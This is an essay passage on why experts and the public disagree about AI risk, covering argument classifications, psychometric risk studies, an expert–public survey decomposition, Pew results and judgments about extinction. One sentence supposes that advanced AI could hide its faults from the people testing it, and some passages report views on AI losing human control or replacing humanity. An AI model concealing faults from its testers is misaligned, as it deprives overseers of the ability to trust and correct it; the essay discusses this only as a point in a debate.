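In a larger study of 475 people, some participants learned only that two managers disagreed. They rated causal disagreement higher (3.94) than moral disagreement (3.50), although the researchers had suspected that people would assume a moral conflict. The questions about causes may have seemed more relevant to an office. The language models also have much more information, since they read what each guest said about AI. But if they too tend to assume that disagreements are about causes rather than morals, evaluations would actually make up more than 11.1% of the roots.

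*Why They Disagree* does not fully resolve this problem. It calls its analysis descriptive, meaning that it covers the opinions people express and not where they come from. That is a fair defense of the percentages, but it leaves open whether a speaker's causal claims rest on values the speaker never mentions. Reclassifying the 20 conflicts that fit two types at once changed every reported difference by less than 0.1 points. The ambiguous labels therefore have little effect on the results, but this test does not show that the other labels are right.

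Some guests openly disagreed about the value of human survival. In four arguments that the models classified as optimistic, guests said that machines could carry life and humanity's legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans died out. One guest thought extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because AI might go on to do something interesting. On the other side, two guests argued that a universe without consciousness would have no value. Such views were rare, but they show that an "optimist" about AI may mind human extinction less than others do.

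The choice of topic also favors factual disputes. The conclusions compared on the topic of extinction are mostly about whether the danger is real, so it isn't surprising that people reach them by arguing about causes and forecasts. Arguments over whether to ban or pause the most powerful AI might divide more often over values, because people have to weigh the danger against the downsides of a pause.

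The guests are also unlike the public. In the 2025 version, academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk, and about 88% were men. The guests closest to laypeople were probably those from the arts and media. Across all AI topics, their odds of being pessimistic rather than neutral were 2.6 times those of academics, and their odds of being optimistic rather than neutral were 1.7 times as high. This doesn't show that they split over different premises. The results therefore describe disagreement among well-informed people, and comparing their values with the public's requires surveys that ask both groups the same questions.

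### Would evidence settle the causal disputes?

The researchers grouped the arguments about extinction under five broad questions. The two with the most arguments were whether people can engineer AI's motives and keep control of it, and how quickly AI could become powerful enough to be decisive. The others were whether the danger comes from human misuse or AI acting on its own, whether advanced AI would protect humanity or replace it, and whether precaution is premature or overdue.

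AI's development will settle some of these disagreements. The most common optimistic argument, made by 10 guests, was that AI progress is narrow and gradual, with no visible path to sudden human-level AI. The interviews go back to 2018, and progress since then has already weakened that argument. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 guests, was that an AI with goals at odds with human welfare would end up competing with people or displacing them. That argument is much harder to test before such a system exists.

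In the 2025 version, the researchers judged that experiments or simulations could directly address only a few of the causal questions, such as what regulation achieves. Research might narrow the range of answers on whether people can control advanced AI, but not settle the question. They thought evidence would help least with whether the danger lies in human misuse or in advanced AI itself, because the two sides start from different pictures of what AI is. One side sees it as an artifact that people design, and the other as the product of a process that nobody fully controls. LeCun's comparison with jet engines is a good one if the first picture is right but a poor one if AI can hide its faults from the people testing it, and the safety record of jet engines can't show which picture is correct.

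## Do experts and the public weigh the same risks differently?

People who argue about whether AI is dangerous seldom have to say how much danger they would accept, so we can learn little about this from records of their arguments. Researchers can instead ask experts and laypeople directly in surveys. Psychologists began running such surveys in the 1970s, largely because of nuclear power, which most engineers considered safe and many laypeople did not. This research is called the psychometric study of risk. People rate many hazards on the same scales, and researchers look for what the highly rated hazards have in common.

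### What laypeople meant by risk

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr inferred people's attitudes to risk from the dangers they put up with. He compared death rates and concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from things they have no say in, such as the electricity supply. But people may put up with a danger because they don't know about it or can't escape it, so the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people for their opinions.

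*Rating the Risks* (1979) compared 15 professional risk assessors with students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a business club. Everyone rated 30 activities and technologies by the risk of dying from them. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power first, and the experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked some other hazards higher than laypeople did, such as X-rays, which they ranked 7th and the League members ranked 22nd. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, with a correlation of 0.92. For the lay groups, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.62.

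The researchers also asked for estimates of death tolls, in case laypeople were wrong about them. Students and League members thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, yet they still rated it the riskiest, so better statistics on annual deaths would not have closed the gap. Many also expected a huge number of deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, which the average doesn't capture.

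In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic grouped the features that raise laypeople's risk ratings into two factors. *Dread* covers hazards that people feel they can't control, that could kill many at once, or whose dangers fall on people who don't get the benefits. *Unknown risk* covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. Dread better predicted how risky laypeople thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. A superintelligent AI would score high on both.

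### Is dread a mistake?

Slovic argued that laypeople sometimes lack information but that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns. For example, one hazard might kill 100 mountaineers every year, all of whom know the danger, while another has a 1% chance each year of wiping out a town of 10,000 people who never agreed to the risk. Each kills 100 people a year on average, but someone could know this and still think the second is worse because they care about consent and the survival of communities, which an annual death toll doesn't measure.

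Others thought that public fear distorted policy. Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, complained in 1993 that regulators spent enormous sums removing the last traces of small risks when the same money could have saved more lives elsewhere. This criticism is strongest against concern about features of a hazard that matter only as clues to something else. Newness, for example, matters because people know less about what could go wrong and so are less sure of the probability. Once they have good evidence about the risk, the extra worry should go. But lack of consent remains objectionable however much people learn about the death rate.

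The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg doubted that experts and laypeople thought as differently as Slovic's comparison implied. In a 2002 article, he called the simple picture of experts an "urban legend". That picture rested on 15 people, among them a lawyer, a geographer and an economist, and none of them could have been an expert on all 30 hazards. Sjöberg's own surveys suggested that real specialists rated the risks in their field lower than the public did, but that similar considerations shaped both groups' ratings.

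Sjöberg also noted that dread and novelty explain differences between the average ratings of hazards very well, but only about a fifth of the differences between individual people's ratings. A person's general attitude to a technology often predicted their rating better. Sjöberg argued that attitudes and moral values mattered more than knowledge in how people judged nuclear waste. If so, some people call nuclear power risky because they oppose it, rather than the reverse.

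### Seventy-one possible futures

Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University applied the psychometric approach to AI. Their study appeared in *AI & Society* as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), and the figures here are from its August 2025 preprint, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from "is humorous" to "destroys humanity". Each participant rated a random 15 of them on four six-point scales: how likely the development is, how risky it is for the participant personally, how useful it is, and whether it would be positive or negative if it happened. The researchers call the last rating "value", though "overall judgment" is a clearer name.

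The researchers recruited a public sample of 1,100 people to resemble the German population. The 119 experts were academics whom the researchers found through their own networks, conferences and publications, and about two thirds worked in Germany. The bar for expertise was fairly low. The median expert had five years' experience and five publications, and 62 of the 119 described their knowledge as "basic" or "well-informed" rather than expert.

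The table gives the averages on a scale from −100 to +100.

| Average over all scenarios | Experts | Public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 | +12.5 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 | −15.4 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 | +20.5 |
| Overall judgment | −4.0 | −19.7 | +15.7 |

On average, experts rated the 71 futures as more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. Neither group liked the futures overall, though many of them are things almost nobody would want. The two groups' ratings also overlap heavily, and whether someone is an expert accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the four ratings taken together.

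Brauner and colleagues then estimated how strongly each group's overall judgment depends on risk and benefit, using the formula

overall judgment = constant + (risk weight × perceived risk) + (benefit weight × perceived benefit)

The constant is the judgment of someone who rates risk and benefit at exactly zero.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −10.1 | −3.6 |
| Risk weight | −0.195 | −0.361 |
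| Benefit weight | 0.623 | 0.703 |
| Variation explained | 55% | 82% |

If two laypeople see the same benefit in AI but one sees 10 points more risk, that person's overall judgment of AI is typically 3.6 points lower. Among experts, the difference is only about 2 points. Both groups give benefit more weight than risk, about twice as much among the public and about three times as much among experts.

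### Splitting the gap

Experts could judge AI more favorably than the public because they expect better consequences or because they weigh the same consequences differently. Economists faced the same problem with pay, since men might earn more than women because they had more experience or because employers paid them more for the same experience. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently published a way of separating the two explanations, now known as the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Brauner and colleagues don't use it, but they report enough figures to calculate it.

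Write *x* for a group's average rating of risk or benefit, *w* for the weight the group gives it and *c* for the constant, with *E* for experts and *P* for the public. Then

gap = *w*ₚ × (*x*ₑ − *x*ₚ) + (*w*ₑ − *w*ₚ) × *x*ₑ + (*c*ₑ − *c*ₚ)

with the first two terms added up over risk and benefit. The first term is the difference in perceived consequences, valued at the public's weights. The second is the difference in weights, applied to the experts' perceptions. To get the formula, subtract one group's equation from the other's, then add and subtract *w*ₚ × *x*ₑ, which is what the experts' perceptions would be worth to the public.

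| Source of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Experts see less risk | −0.361 × (19.3 − 34.7) | +5.6 |
| Experts see more benefit | 0.703 × (15.3 + 5.2) | +14.4 |
| Experts give risk less weight | (−0.195 + 0.361) × 19.3 | +3.2 |
| Experts give benefit less weight | (0.623 − 0.703) × 15.3 | −1.2 |
| Different constants | −10.1 + 3.6 | −6.5 |
| Total | | +15.5 |

(The total differs slightly from the measured gap of 15.7 because of rounding.)

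Differences in perception account for 20.0 points, more than the whole gap. If laypeople kept their own weights but saw AI's risks and benefits as the experts do, their average judgment would rise from −19.7 to about zero, a little above the experts' −4.0. Nearly three quarters of those 20 points come from perceived benefit. The experts in this study are more favorable to AI mainly because they think it will be more useful, and secondarily because they think it is safer.

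The result depends somewhat on whose weights are used to value the difference in perceptions. With the experts' weights, perceptions contribute 15.8 points and weights 6.2, and perceptions still explain the whole gap. The split between weights and constants is less meaningful because it depends on where the scale has its zero. If the same answers ran from 0 to 200, the weights would contribute 10.6 points instead of 2.0 and the constants −15.1 instead of −6.5, though their sum would still be −4.5. This method therefore can't establish exactly what share of the gap comes from differences in weighing.

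The weights above come from comparing people, and show whether those who see more risk in AI generally judge it more harshly than others in their group. Brauner and colleagues also compared scenarios, which shows whether each group judges the riskier futures more harshly than the safer ones. In the scenario comparison, the risk weights are −0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public. The researchers take this as further evidence that risk influences experts less, but the difference is smaller than the standard error of either weight. Experts did give benefit somewhat more weight (0.795 against 0.710).

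Comparing scenarios seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by weighing risks, because it shows how one group's judgments change from safe uses of AI to dangerous ones. By that standard, experts and laypeople dislike risk about equally. On either comparison, most of the gap in the decomposition comes from what the two groups expect AI to bring.

### What goes into a risk rating

Those 20 points shouldn't be read as a factual disagreement, because a risk rating isn't a forecast. The survey asked "How do you assess the risk of this development for yourself personally?", with answers from low to high. To answer, each person had to decide how to combine how likely something is with how bad it would be for them.

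Experts rated the destruction of humanity very unlikely (−76.0), while the public was much less sure (−19.8), a difference of 56 points. Yet the experts' rating of the personal risk was fairly high, at 30.7, only about 12 points below the public's 42.3. Many experts seem to have been rating how dangerous the event would be if it happened, rather than multiplying its severity by its likelihood.

People's feelings about AI may also shape how they judge its risks. Laypeople who saw more risk in AI tended to see much less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. Among experts the correlation was −0.30. A technology can be both very useful and very dangerous, and powerful AI is an obvious candidate. Psychologists have explained the negative correlation between perceived risk and benefit by an *affect heuristic*, in which people base both ratings on a general liking or dislike. In experiments on other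 technologies, people who learned that a technology had large benefits went on to rate it as less risky, although nobody had told them anything about its dangers.

If that happens with AI, the formula reverses cause and effect. A layperson who dislikes the idea of machines making decisions might rate AI as risky and useless for that reason, and the decomposition would count the dislike as a difference in perceived consequences. The factual part is therefore at most 20 points and could be much smaller.

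The likelihood ratings are less prone to this problem because people gave their overall judgment assuming the development had happened. Comparing the two ratings for each scenario separates forecasts from evaluations better than any of the averages does.

| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Overall judgment, experts | Overall judgment, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
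| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 18.1 | −50.8 | −45.8 |
| destroys many jobs | 56.5 | 45.7 | 2.9 | −33.5 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47.4 | 29.7 | 38.5 | −15.1 |
| supervises our behavior in public | 70.8 | 55.2 | −51.0 | −21.9 |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | −80.8 | −43.4 |

Experts and laypeople disagree strongly about whether humans will lose control of AI but agree on how bad that would be, so that dispute looks factual. Their dispute over job losses looks more like one about values. Both groups think AI will probably destroy many jobs, and they rate the personal risk about the same (46.4 and 48.7), but experts are almost neutral about the losses and laypeople are clearly against them. Values aren't the whole explanation, though, since experts may expect new jobs to replace the old ones, and academics may picture other people's jobs disappearing.

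Experts are sometimes more concerned than the public. They objected more to AI surveillance in public places and thought it more likely.

The ratings in the last row, for the destruction of humanity, are harder to interpret. The public rated it at −43.4, between the second- and third-worst of the six possible answers, and slightly less bad than AI deciding on hiring and firing (−45.5). Experts rated it less bad than the misuse of AI by criminals. Probably neither group means this literally. People who think a scenario is absurd may not rate it carefully, and laypeople's answers tend to stay closer to the middle of the scale. Each expert figure also rests on only about 25 people, because each person rated only 15 scenarios. Although a six-point scale can show whether people like or dislike a scenario, it can't show how much worse extinction is than unemployment.

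### The same comparison in the United States

The largest survey to ask both groups the same questions is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between August and October 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults, recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and 1,013 AI experts. It defined experts as U.S. residents who had written papers for or spoken at any of 21 AI conferences and who confirmed that their work involved AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as research.

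In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The gap varies greatly by subject.

| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on… | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
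| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

Experts are as pessimistic as the public about AI's effect on elections, and slightly more of them are very worried about people getting false information from AI (70% against 66%). Equal shares, 55%, are very worried about biased decisions. The public worries much more about job losses (56% against 25%) and about people losing touch with one another (57% against 37%). Some of the gap over jobs comes from different forecasts, since 64% of the public and 39% of experts expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. But when Pew asked about particular occupations, the public wasn't always more pessimistic. Only 33% of laypeople expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts.

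The experts differed among themselves almost as much as they differed from the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The experts' overall figure was 56%, which implies that roughly three quarters of them were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still far above the public's. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in industry.

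The public's answers differed more between surveys than the experts' did. Experts on the LEAP forecasting panel in 2026 gave almost the same answer about the country's future as Pew's experts had in 2024, but 42% of LEAP's public sample was positive, compared with 17% of Pew's. The two public samples came from different panels at different times, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is a change of opinion. This is a reason not to give much weight to the exact size of the gap between experts and the public.

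Experts and the public have very different expectations of AI, but they differ little on policy. In Pew's survey, 57% of experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Majorities of both groups (56% of experts and about 60% of the public) worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much.

That agreement is more limited than it looks, however, because the question doesn't measure how much regulation people want. An expert who wants companies to report accidents and a layperson who wants to ban AI from hospitals could both say they fear too little regulation. The answer options also affect the results. In a 2025 survey cited by Stanford HAI that offered "not sure" as an answer, 41% of Americans said federal regulation wouldn't go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third weren't sure.

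### How bad is extinction?

The most important value judgment about catastrophic risk is how much worse extinction would be than a disaster that some people survive. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because only the second would prevent future generations from existing.

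Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 members of the British and American public and British students. Participants thought humanity should prevent its own extinction, but most didn't consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe whose survivors could rebuild. In the British public sample, fewer than a quarter considered it uniquely bad.

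More people found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species, when extinction involved less direct harm (for example, because everyone became infertile), or when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. About three quarters found it uniquely bad when told that survival would lead to an extremely good future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on a catastrophe's immediate deaths and suffering. They also surveyed a small group of people devoted to reducing existential risk, most of whom found extinction uniquely bad.

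This is some of the best evidence that specialists in existential risk and laypeople differ in their values, and that difference can change which dangers they prioritize. Suppose two people agree that one threat has a 5% chance of killing 60% of humanity and another has a 1% chance of killing everyone. With a population of eight billion, the expected deaths are 240 million for the first threat and 80 million for the second, so someone who counts only present lives would prioritize the first. Someone who thinks extinction is at least four times as bad as the deaths alone, because it also eliminates humanity's future, would prioritize the second.

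Yet the same study suggests that this difference in values is not very firm. Asking people to think about the long term changed many answers, although it gave them no new facts. Some people who work on existential risk may simply have spent more time thinking about the future. The answers also depend on a forecast of how good the future would be without extinction, because that affects how much extinction would destroy.

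### How much risk is too much?

Whether a risk is acceptable is a separate question from how bad the outcome would be. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked participants how much safer each technology should become. Participants wanted most of the technologies to be safer, including many they considered very beneficial.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should become society's top priority. According to an earlier preprint of the work, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be about 30% to justify that priority. Respondents did want society to spend much more on prevention than it does.

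By that standard, experts and the public would still have different priorities even if they agreed completely about AI. The concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI. A layperson who accepted that figure would still be below the 30% at which the typical respondent would put extinction first, but someone who gives great weight to future generations might put it first at 1%.

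The 30% doesn't measure how much risk people would accept, since a danger can be intolerable without being the most urgent problem. It may also be as sensitive to wording as the public's estimates of extinction, which fell sharply when the answer format changed from percentages to "1 in X". People who use 5% to mean "unlikely" may use 30% to mean "quite likely", in which case the ratio between the two numbers has no precise meaning. The question also leaves out the benefits to society of running the risk. To measure how much AI risk people would accept, a survey would have to specify the benefits, who receives them and what the alternative is.

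### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on the odds

Rosenberg and colleagues quote one skeptic in the adversarial collaboration as saying that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying and a 25% chance call for the same policy response, since both are "too damn high". Those figures are close to the two camps' medians for that event, 1% and 32%. Another skeptic said that skeptics consider 1% a high risk.

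As with Ruth and Omar, the answer depends on how large the policy's downsides are. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save 4.8 million lives in expectation if the probability is 1%, and 120 million if it is 25%. A safety test with downsides equivalent to one million deaths is worthwhile at either probability, but a long pause in AI development that causes 20 million deaths by delaying medical advances is worthwhile only at 25%. (The figures for downsides are invented for illustration.) The skeptic is right about measures with small downsides, and there may be enough of those for both camps to work on.

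Conversely, two people may agree that the chance is 1% and care equally about every life, yet disagree about the pause because they disagree about what AI will do for medicine. If one thinks the delay would cause 20 million deaths and the other thinks it would cause two million, the first will oppose the pause and the second will support it. Pew found that 84% of experts and 44% of the public were optimistic about AI's effect on medical care, which suggests that experts would more often expect the higher death toll from delay. Laypeople could then be more willing than experts to slow AI down, even if they fear catastrophe no more than experts do, because they expect to lose less by waiting.
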